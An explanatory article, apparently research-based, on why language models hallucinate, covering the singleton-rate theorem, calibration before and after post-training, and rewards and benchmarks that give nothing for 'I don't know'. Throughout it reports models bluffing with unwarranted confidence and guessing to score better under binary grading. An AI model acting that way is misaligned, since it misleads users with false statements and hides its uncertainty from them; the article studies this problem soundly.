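With 10,000 statements, the formula gives a negative minimum error rate, which is uninformative. With 100 million, any calibrated model must get at least about 18% of its responses wrong when questions come up as often as they do in the training source.

The errors in the theorem mostly concern people whose birthdays aren't in the data at all. The theorem uses the singletons only to estimate how many such people will come up, and doesn't imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorises every date it reads, including those it reads only once, and guesses only about the others. In the example with 100 million statements, this learner's error rate is at most about 20%, so the 18% floor is close to the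 best a calibrated model can do.

The proof works because facts missing from the training data can't affect training, so one can treat the missing birthdays as if they were picked at random afterward. Whatever the model has learned, its labels for those dates are then no better than coin flips on average.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the collection doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model learns to produce the phrase about as often as it appears in the text. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" records what the writer didn't know, so it gives the model no reason to abstain when asked about someone else whose birthday is missing from its training data.

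#### Where the estimate applies

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give country capitals as a contrasting case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their paper later published in *Nature*. Nearly every capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is about zero. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect errors, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

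The 18% figure describes a base model and assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training source mentions them, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast for a particular chatbot. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where this assumption fails. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about celebrities would see fewer errors.

Real collections also aren't random samples. Developers remove duplicate pages, so a fact that appeared three times may now appear once, even though people missing from the collection are no more likely to come up. Counting the facts that appear only once in a cleaned collection could therefore overstate the problem.

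### Errors with other causes

The validity test may be hard because the model is badly suited to the task, not only because facts are missing. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s, choose each word using only the two before it. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to choose the next word, so it can't use the pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

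Kalai and colleagues think letter counting is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 handles "DEEPSEEK" as chunks of several letters, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, the related reasoning model, spells the word out before it answers and counts the Ds reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds came from the model rather than from missing information.

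False references may belong here too. Researchers publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on web pages, in CVs and in other papers. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet chatbots are known for inventing them. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. The team suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is reasonable, but it comes after the fact. A low singleton rate never guarantees a low error rate, so the theorem is consistent with the results for both capitals and references, but it would have been hard to use it to predict the results for references.

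Three other causes are more familiar:

- **Hard computation.** No amount of text makes it practical to decrypt a message protected by strong encryption. A model can say that it doesn't know, but if it gives a definite answer it will almost certainly be wrong.
- **Unfamiliar prompts.** A model may stumble on a question unlike those in its training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as one that could trip some models up.
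- **False training text.** A base model reproduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories that people have written down. Post-training reduces some of these errors.

These errors also have different remedies. Better training text would help with errors learned from false text, and a program that counts letters would fix letter counting, in line with Lamentillo's proposal to give models tools. Neither remedy would provide a birthday that was never published.

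### Testing the theory

In a talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They call a fact that appears exactly once a monofact.

Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 entries listing six film details: an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. It then generated 10,000 new entries, and any that weren't in the full set of true entries counted as hallucinations. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts repeated in the training data to change the monofact rate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the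 hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

A hallucination rate of 50% can be consistent with a monofact rate of 100% because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and these models became less calibrated as the monofact rate rose. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, so they use the theory to predict whether the hallucination rate will rise or fall, not its exact value.

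They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. The monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again hallucinated less, and they also learned faster.

This result agrees with the theory, but it isn't a clean test. The number of training examples stayed the same, so a dataset with fewer monofacts also had fewer people in it and repeated each of them more. Chang and colleagues had already found that repetition helps a model retain a fact. More practice on fewer facts could therefore explain at least part of the improvement without invoking calibration. Kalai and colleagues say the experiments largely corroborate their account. The experimental paper's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who had proposed the theory.

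#### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

If calibration causes a model to make errors, making the model less calibrated might reduce them. Miao and Kearns tried this by repeating a small part of the training data. In some of the bigram models, one extra count for about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the rate by about 40%.

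The model became overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produced them more often and doubtful ones less often. This improved what it wrote when it wasn't asked a specific question. But when Miao and Kearns gave it a name and asked it to complete the birthday, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, while a model trained normally kept slowly improving. The repetition would therefore do little for a user who asks for one person's birthday.

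Repeating examples late in training is the closest thing in these experiments to last-minute cramming. It reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to the models behind today's chatbots. Repeating examples early worked better for GPT-2, reducing hallucination by 8–10%. Repeating them both early and late helped neither family. Because the results vary so much between models, and all come from small ones, it would be risky to draw a lesson from them about when to repeat material in full-scale pretraining.

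### Is calibration really to blame?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the right property to focus on. They work with Kalai and Vempala's original 2024 version of the theory, which had no prompts or abstentions. They replace calibration with a simpler property they call innovation, the probability that a model makes a statement not found in its training data. Under the 2024 assumptions, any model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that hallucinates must also be innovating, because the theory assumes that everything in the training data is true.

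The 2024 result still stands, because calibration combined with many missing facts leads a model to make new statements. But a developer can't prevent false statements just by making the model miscalibrated. The model also has to stop making new statements. For example, the model that put 60% on one wrong birthday was badly miscalibrated and still almost always wrong.

Das and Srivastava also found that, under its basic assumptions, the 2024 bound weakened as the collection grew and eventually gave no guarantee, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Their own bounds depend on the rate of innovation and don't weaken as the collection grows.

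This framework relies on the strong assumption that, given what the training data contains, all statements missing from it are equally likely to be true. This is about right for birthdays. But if a collection says that Mia was born in Paris and that Paris is in France, a model can safely add that she was born in France, even if no page says so. Much of what people want from a language model is new statements like this, and the result doesn't show that they are risky. The 2024 framework also counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could produce it. Das and Srivastava give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which by this definition hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the researcher decide which statements are errors.

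Other theorists have found that a learner can avoid errors if it gives up some variety. Das and Srivastava recount that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved a learner can eventually produce new sentences that are all correct in an unknown language, even if it sees only correct examples and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Later work, summarised by Kalai and colleagues, showed that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid sentences or fails to cover the full range of valid ones. Miao and Kearns's T5 model showed a similar tradeoff when it hallucinated less by returning to the facts it had practised.

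### A system that abstains need not err

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that every language model must hallucinate because it is a computer program. In their first proof, they list all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one answer wrong.

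The logic works, but the truth in this proof is an artificial one, made to contradict the models. It doesn't identify any real question that a real model will get wrong. (A second proof, meant to show that every model fails infinitely often, contains a slip. The rule that should return to each model again and again picks it only once, though another rule would repair the proof.)

Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case, so a model that always answers yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. This argument doesn't apply to a model that can refuse to answer. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and regard refusal as revealing incompleteness, but refusing to answer isn't hallucinating.

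Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a simple machine. It has a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to anything else. It makes no errors, so hallucination isn't inevitable for every system. Their bound implies that such a machine must have a large calibration error, δ, if the validity test is hard, and it does, because it abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text. They therefore claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, or more exactly for calibrated base models on facts they can't infer.

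Kalai and colleagues therefore write in the *Nature* version that aligned models, which should not hallucinate, "should be poorly calibrated". They mean calibration against the training text. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is asked about a stranger no longer matches that text, but its confidence can still be well calibrated, with answers given at 90% confidence being right 90% of the time.

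### Calibrated overall, overconfident about strangers

In an experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, a model became overconfident about people missing from its training data without any post-training. This seems to conflict with the claim that pretraining produces calibrated models.

However, calibration is an average, so a model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about one group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 70% confidence, 900 about people in its training data and 100 about people who aren't. If it gets 675 of the first group and 25 of the second right, it is right 70% of the time overall and so perfectly calibrated at this level. But it is right only 25% of the time about the people missing from its training data, so it is overconfident about them by 45 points and slightly underconfident about everyone else.

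The average loss can also include no strangers at all. Zucchet and colleagues trained their small model on a fixed group of people who kept reappearing. Once the model had seen them all, confident guesses about strangers could not raise its loss, so training did not discourage them. In full-scale pretraining, new people keep appearing, and a confident wrong guess about one of them raises the loss sharply. Large base models may therefore be less overconfident about strangers than the small model was, although we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

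### What the order of the text can't change

The singleton theorem covers any method of learning from the N examples. Arranging them from easy to hard, adding checkpoints or going over them many times wouldn't change the lower limit on a calibrated model's error rate. The learner that memorises every birthday is nearly the opposite of a crammer, since it forgets nothing and never mixes people up. It still gets about a fifth of its responses wrong in the worked example, because its training data doesn't contain those answers and it guesses a date as often as the text states one.

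Cramming therefore can't explain this part of the error, but it may explain some of the rest. Real models forget facts that appear only once in training, so they probably do worse than the perfect memoriser, and putting the training text in a better order might close some of that gap.

Changing the content of the collection would do more than changing its order, but only if the new pages contain new facts. Rewriting a rare biography in five different ways, as Allen-Zhu and Li recommend, should help a model recall that person, and it would lower the singleton count. But the rewrites aren't fresh samples from the world, and just as many people would still be missing from the data.

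The theorem does not rule out Lamentillo's lessons in honesty, because it allows a model to abstain if the model departs from its training text. The lessons would have to teach the model to say "I don't know" where the people who wrote that text gave an answer.

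## How do the later stages of training teach a model to bluff?

Post-training has made confidence a worse guide to accuracy in most models that researchers have measured. Yet it is the obvious stage to teach a model when to say "I don't know", because developers choose the example answers and the rewards.

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. They compare the probability the model assigned to an answer on multiple-choice questions with how often that answer was right. The two matched closely in the base model but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts to support their claim that pretraining produces calibrated models. But the charts cover only one model, and they can't show which part of its post-training made its calibration worse.

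### Measuring confidence before and after

Newer studies use open models whose makers released versions from before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, and calculated the expected calibration error:

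ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

An error of zero means perfect calibration.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | Calibration error, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 → 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 → 24.2 points |
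| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 → 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 24.5 points |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The smaller Gemma model was right 58% of the time and had a calibration error of 42 points, about the largest possible at that accuracy, which suggests that it was close to 100% confident in nearly every answer. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that base models were generally better calibrated on medical questions too.

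The chat format explains only a little of this. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models, the calibration error was still 13.1 points higher on average. Adding the markers that divide a conversation into turns raised it by another 2.7 points.

#### Answers in the model's own words

Most questions don't come with four options, and a model can word the same answer in many ways. So in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They took the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, then checked whether that answer was right. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, using models with 0.5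 to 72 billion parameters.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss. Kalai and colleagues had argued that pretraining corrects a mismatch at one confidence cut-off because this lowers the loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues extend that argument to every level of confidence. The extended argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

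Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should preserve some of this pressure towards calibration, unlike training on rewards or preferences. Results from three versions of Mistral-7B fit this explanation. The version trained with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

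A small calculation shows why a reward for correct answers has this effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a calibrated model gives the first in 60% of attempts and the second in 40%. The first is right with probability 0.6, so the model's average score is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the model always gave the first answer, it would score 0.6 on average. Reinforcement learning pushes it to do this, so a researcher who samples it 50 times will get the same answer every time and measure 100% confidence, even though that answer is right 60% of the time. The model hasn't lost any knowledge, and its answers are right more often. But it no longer gives different answers when it is unsure, the way DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Kalai's birthday, so a user can't detect its uncertainty by asking again.

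Supervised fine-tuning may not be harmless either. *BaseCal* (2026), which compares versions of OLMo 2 from successive stages of post-training, cites evidence that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback cause overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier study that attributed much of the overconfidence to fine-tuning on example answers, especially ones written by other models. Both findings could be right, because the argument from the loss implies calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

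Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems. Their most common answer to a school-level problem was almost always right, but many individual attempts were wrong, so the most common answer led by only a modest margin. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school-level problems, but they were overconfident on competition-style ones. Post-training therefore doesn't always raise confidence above accuracy, at least by this measure.

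#### Confidence in words

Users normally see only what a model writes, and base models are much worse at stating their confidence than at assigning probabilities to answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model for a percentage on every answer option, the base models' calibration errors ranged from 17 to 52 points, and the post-trained models did even worse. So pretraining seems to give models well-calibrated probabilities but not the ability to report them.

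The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The researchers put the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be right. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher for the model's "own" answer, depending on how they asked. The answers were identical, so this difference can't reflect knowledge about whether they were right.

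### Example answers that the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning could teach bluffing through its example answers. If the examples include birthdays that the model had not seen before fine-tuning, it might learn to name a date whenever it is asked for one, instead of learning the correct dates. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who suggested this in 2023.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

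The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm if training stopped before it had learned most of them. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes, by which time the model could reproduce every training answer. When all the facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on test questions that the base model had answered reliably.

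Across all the mixtures, a straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

where accuracy is in per cent, and k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned. Learning an unknown fact thus cost about as much as learning a known one gained. The damage extended to kinds of question that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers without any basis in what it knew.

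#### A bad habit or a damaged memory?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirm the damage but explain it differently in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

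They then taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", while others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions trained the model to answer questions about places it had never encountered, so if the harm came from a habit of answering without knowing, accuracy on real places should have fallen by similar amounts. With a million invented places, it fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were codes.

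With 10,000 places, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 10.3 for full names, and in between for mixtures of the two. It was larger when the model's internal representations of the invented places more closely resembled those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to interference, in which teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes it towards placing Milan there. Penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier outputs cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, with almost no effect on how well it learned the new facts.

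This result is strong evidence against habit as the main cause of errors on facts the model used to know. The result resembles the overwriting that Zucchet and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned their small model on new people. But models bluff mostly on questions they could never answer, and Kaplan and colleagues didn't count errors on those.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the effect of such questions. They proposed that a model which can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions learns a general response to them instead. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. When tested on new questions, the model still chose among all four letters on familiar ones, but it favoured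 B and C more as the questions became less familiar.

They then trained three versions of the model on trivia questions. The first learned the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on "I don't know" answers just as often, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

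So a developer who wants the model to abstain has to know what the model doesn't know. Even excellent answers written by an expert could teach the model to guess, if they depend on facts missing from its pretraining. Lamentillo's preference for expert teaching doesn't avoid this problem unless the experts first test what the model knows.

### Reward models that favour confidence

Reward models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and the usual loss for each pair is

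loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where R is the reward model's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. Like the pretraining loss, the formula contains no term for truth, so the reward model can pick up any feature that tends to go with preferred answers.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models are biased towards confidence. The researchers took answers that people had already marked as better or worse and added a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward model consistently favoured the more confident copy, even for the worse answers, where lower confidence would have been more suitable.

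A language model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to state high confidence. Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after preference training, asking each version to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The earlier versions gave a range of scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores.

To test whether the bias was the cause, the researchers retrained a reward model to reward high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher when trained with the corrected reward model than with the ordinary one. This supports the idea that the bias caused some of the error.

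The experiment doesn't show that people prefer confident answers. The usual preference data contains few answers with confidence scores, so the reward models must have applied some other pattern to the scores. Perhaps good answers in the data tended to sound confident, but the experiment didn't test this. A score at the end of an answer is also a crude proxy for tone.

Preference training could cause overconfidence even without this bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work on "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates its probability on the favoured answer and gives little to others that might also be right. The effect is like the one in the 60% example above, except that a judge's preference replaces the correct answer.

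### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues put more weight on binary grading, which gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. They prove in Observation 1 that abstaining is never the best response to a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Some answer must have a chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while an abstention always scores zero.

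For example, a model that is 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing would earn about 100 points but produce about 900 false statements.

In one real case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a version of their model to answer "I don't know" to the unknown half of the fine-tuning questions. At the best stopping point, it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got about 36% of the questions right and 22% wrong, and left 41% unanswered. The ordinary model answered every question, getting 43% right and 57% wrong. A binary test would therefore rank the ordinary model higher, although it made more than twice as many false statements.

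Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair, used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates answers to users' requests from 1 to 10. But its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the other nine also use a language model to check answers, and it may sometimes accept a wrong one.

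Observation 1 describes the best strategy for a test, but doesn't by itself show that training teaches models to follow it. Developers don't normally train on benchmark questions, but they compare models and training methods by their scores, so they may keep whatever makes a model guess more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that training improves what developers measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the survey didn't trace how any company had used the scores.

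#### The same rule as a reward

The link is more direct when developers use binary grading as the reward in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues tested this with two reward rules on trivia questions. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. Under the first, "I don't know" also lost 3 points, so the model had nothing to lose by guessing, just as with binary grading. Under the second, "I don't know" scored 0, so a guess was worthwhile only if

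2p − 3(1 − p) > 0

where p is the probability of being right. That requires p to be above 60%. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and more, while the second abstained more and more. The data and the training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that reward rules nearer the overconfident end of a scale tended to produce more overconfident models.

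#### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) examined the kind of reinforcement developers use to improve reasoning. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems, rewarding correct final answers. Then they tested whether the models would still decline questions that have no answer.

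They made their own unanswerable problems by having o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, alter ordinary ones in one of five ways:

- delete a necessary fact
- make a necessary fact vague
- add an impossible condition
- refer to something that the problem never mentions
- remove the question itself

For example, one problem gives the average of a row of consecutive whole numbers after one has been erased. It doesn't give the starting number, so many answers are possible. Although the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, a model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

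After training, all four models declined to answer less often. On one set of unanswerable word problems written by people, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B declined 30% of the time before this training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other rates after training were close to zero. Shi and colleagues call this loss of refusals the hallucination tax.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for declining those. The same Qwen model now declined 85% of the word problems. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although it had trained only on mathematics. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed on the mathematical questions until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

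The improvement came with a drop in the Qwen model's accuracy, from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition. Flaws in the altered problems may explain part of the drop. The researchers manually checked 300 samples from the two models they considered for altering the problems, and judged about 87% of o3-mini's alterations to be correct. The training therefore probably rewarded the model for refusing some problems that did have an answer.

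The factual result is also weak evidence because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on the unanswerable ones. The new reward was still binary for ordinary problems. It taught the models to recognise questions that have no answer, which is different from recognising questions whose answer they haven't learned, such as a birthday that wasn't in their training data.

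### Errors that post-training removes

Post-training can also make models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite. Raters can recognise many of these as false and prefer a better answer, but they would have to look up a birthday to know it was wrong.

Fine-tuning can also help a model use what it has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on facts that the base model produced some of the time. On test questions about such facts, accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training only on facts that the model always got right. Accuracy also rose in all six of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' models, which is consistent with this finding.

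A model can make these gains and still become more overconfident. If its accuracy goes from 50% to 58% while its confidence rises from 55% to nearly 100%, it makes fewer errors but gives much less warning of them. A developer who checks only accuracy would see an improvement.

### Which stage is responsible?

Post-training causes much of a language model's unwarranted confidence, although much of the guessing itself comes from pretraining. When a base model names a birthday it has never read, its probabilities can still be spread across many dates, which shows that it is guessing. The model becomes overconfident when it puts most of its probability on one date without having learned anything new about the person.

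Base models have calibration problems too. One that is well calibrated on average can be overconfident about a particular group, such as the people missing from the training data in the earlier example, and base models also do badly when asked to state their confidence in words. Among the possible causes of bluffing in post-training, the evidence is strongest for rewards that give nothing for abstaining, because Kang and colleagues changed only the reward and the guessing changed with it. Researchers still dispute how much supervised fine-tuning contributes.

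Post-training may also stop a model from expressing uncertainty that it still represents internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of base models that corresponds to confidence. Shifting the activity of the post-trained versions along the same direction changed the confidence they stated in all three model families tested. This suggests that the signal survives post-training in some form.

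## Would more reinforcement, or a different reward, stop the bluffing?

Lamentillo's phrase "sprinkle of reinforcement" fairly described some leading models in 2024. Developers have since used far more reinforcement, mainly to improve reasoning. That should have reduced bluffing if too little reinforcement was the cause, but if models bluff because the reward favours guessing, developers need to change the reward.

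### How much reinforcement do models get?

The idea that reinforcement plays only a small part in learning is older than chatbots. In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Learning from raw data, as models do in pretraining, was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He reasoned, much as Turing had, that a reward carries very little information. LeCun estimated that a learner gets a few bits from rewards on some of its attempts at a task, but millions of bits from each sample of raw data.

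DeepSeek-V3, the model that gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, had very little reinforcement compared with its pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2,664,000 GPU hours, each equal to one training chip working for an hour. Preparing the model for long documents took another 119,000 hours, and all of post-training, which includes reinforcement, took 5,000. Post-training was therefore less than 0.2% of the total, or about $10,000 at the report's assumed price of $2 an hour. This probably understates the reinforcement behind the model, because V3 also learned from DeepSeek-R1 models, which had themselves been trained with reinforcement.

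A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that spending on post-training was more than 10% of spending on pretraining, over fifty times the earlier proportion. The paper argued that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their makers spent too little on post-training. The 10% covers all of post-training, not only reinforcement.

Some developers now use heavy reinforcement. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article by Digital Applied, reports that the code-editor company Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came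 from post-training alone.

The evidence for the industry as a whole is thinner. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, the OpenAI co-founder said that developers now used more computing power for reinforcement than for pretraining, but he based this on "what people say on Twitter". The companies behind the leading models of 2026 generally don't publish the split. The makers of Olmo 3 do publish such details, and Ettinger and colleagues say that pretraining still took most of its GPU hours.

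### Why computing power is a poor measure of teaching

A large reinforcement budget doesn't necessarily give the model much instruction. In pretraining, a 10,000-token text gives the model 10,000 predictions to compare with the right answer. In the usual kind of reinforcement, the model writes a 10,000-token answer and receives one score. Sutskever told Patel that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before anything grades its solution, and that it learns nothing until then.

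If the score is simply right or wrong, the most information it can carry, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of being right. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%, because the score is then nearly always what one would expect. A model that guesses a birthday at random is right once in 365 attempts, so each graded guess is worth about 0.03 bits. Reading the date once is worth 8.5.

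DeepSeek-V3.2's training method shows how the score reaches the model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the method gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = score of the answer − average score of the group

Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the scores depend only on the final result, training reinforces a false statement halfway through an answer that ends correctly as much as the sound steps around it. If the answers in the group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

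Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. He thinks value functions would make reinforcement more efficient, but that a model could learn the same things more slowly without them.

Shares of computing power are also hard to compare because reinforcement uses chips less efficiently. The model spends much of the time generating answers, which leaves more of each chip idle. In estimating training costs, Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes that developers get 15–35% of a chip's peak performance in pretraining but 5–20% in reinforcement. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip does half as many calculations in an hour of reinforcement as in an hour of pretraining.

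But the number of bits doesn't measure how useful the information is. Much of the information in a web page is about wording that nobody needs a model to remember, while a score on the model's own attempt shows whether the attempt worked. Richard Sutton says language models never experience this kind of consequence when they imitate text.

Researchers also disagree about how much further reinforcement can take models. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that OpenAI scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that developers then turned to reinforcement. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that pretraining improved along a predictable curve, but nobody has published a well-fitted curve for reinforcement. It cites Ord's estimate that reinforcement would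 need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain comparable to one GPT generation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind such estimates are thin, and that reinforcement has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. This dispute is about ability, and a more capable model may bluff just as readily when it doesn't know something.

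### New ability, or more reliable use of the old?

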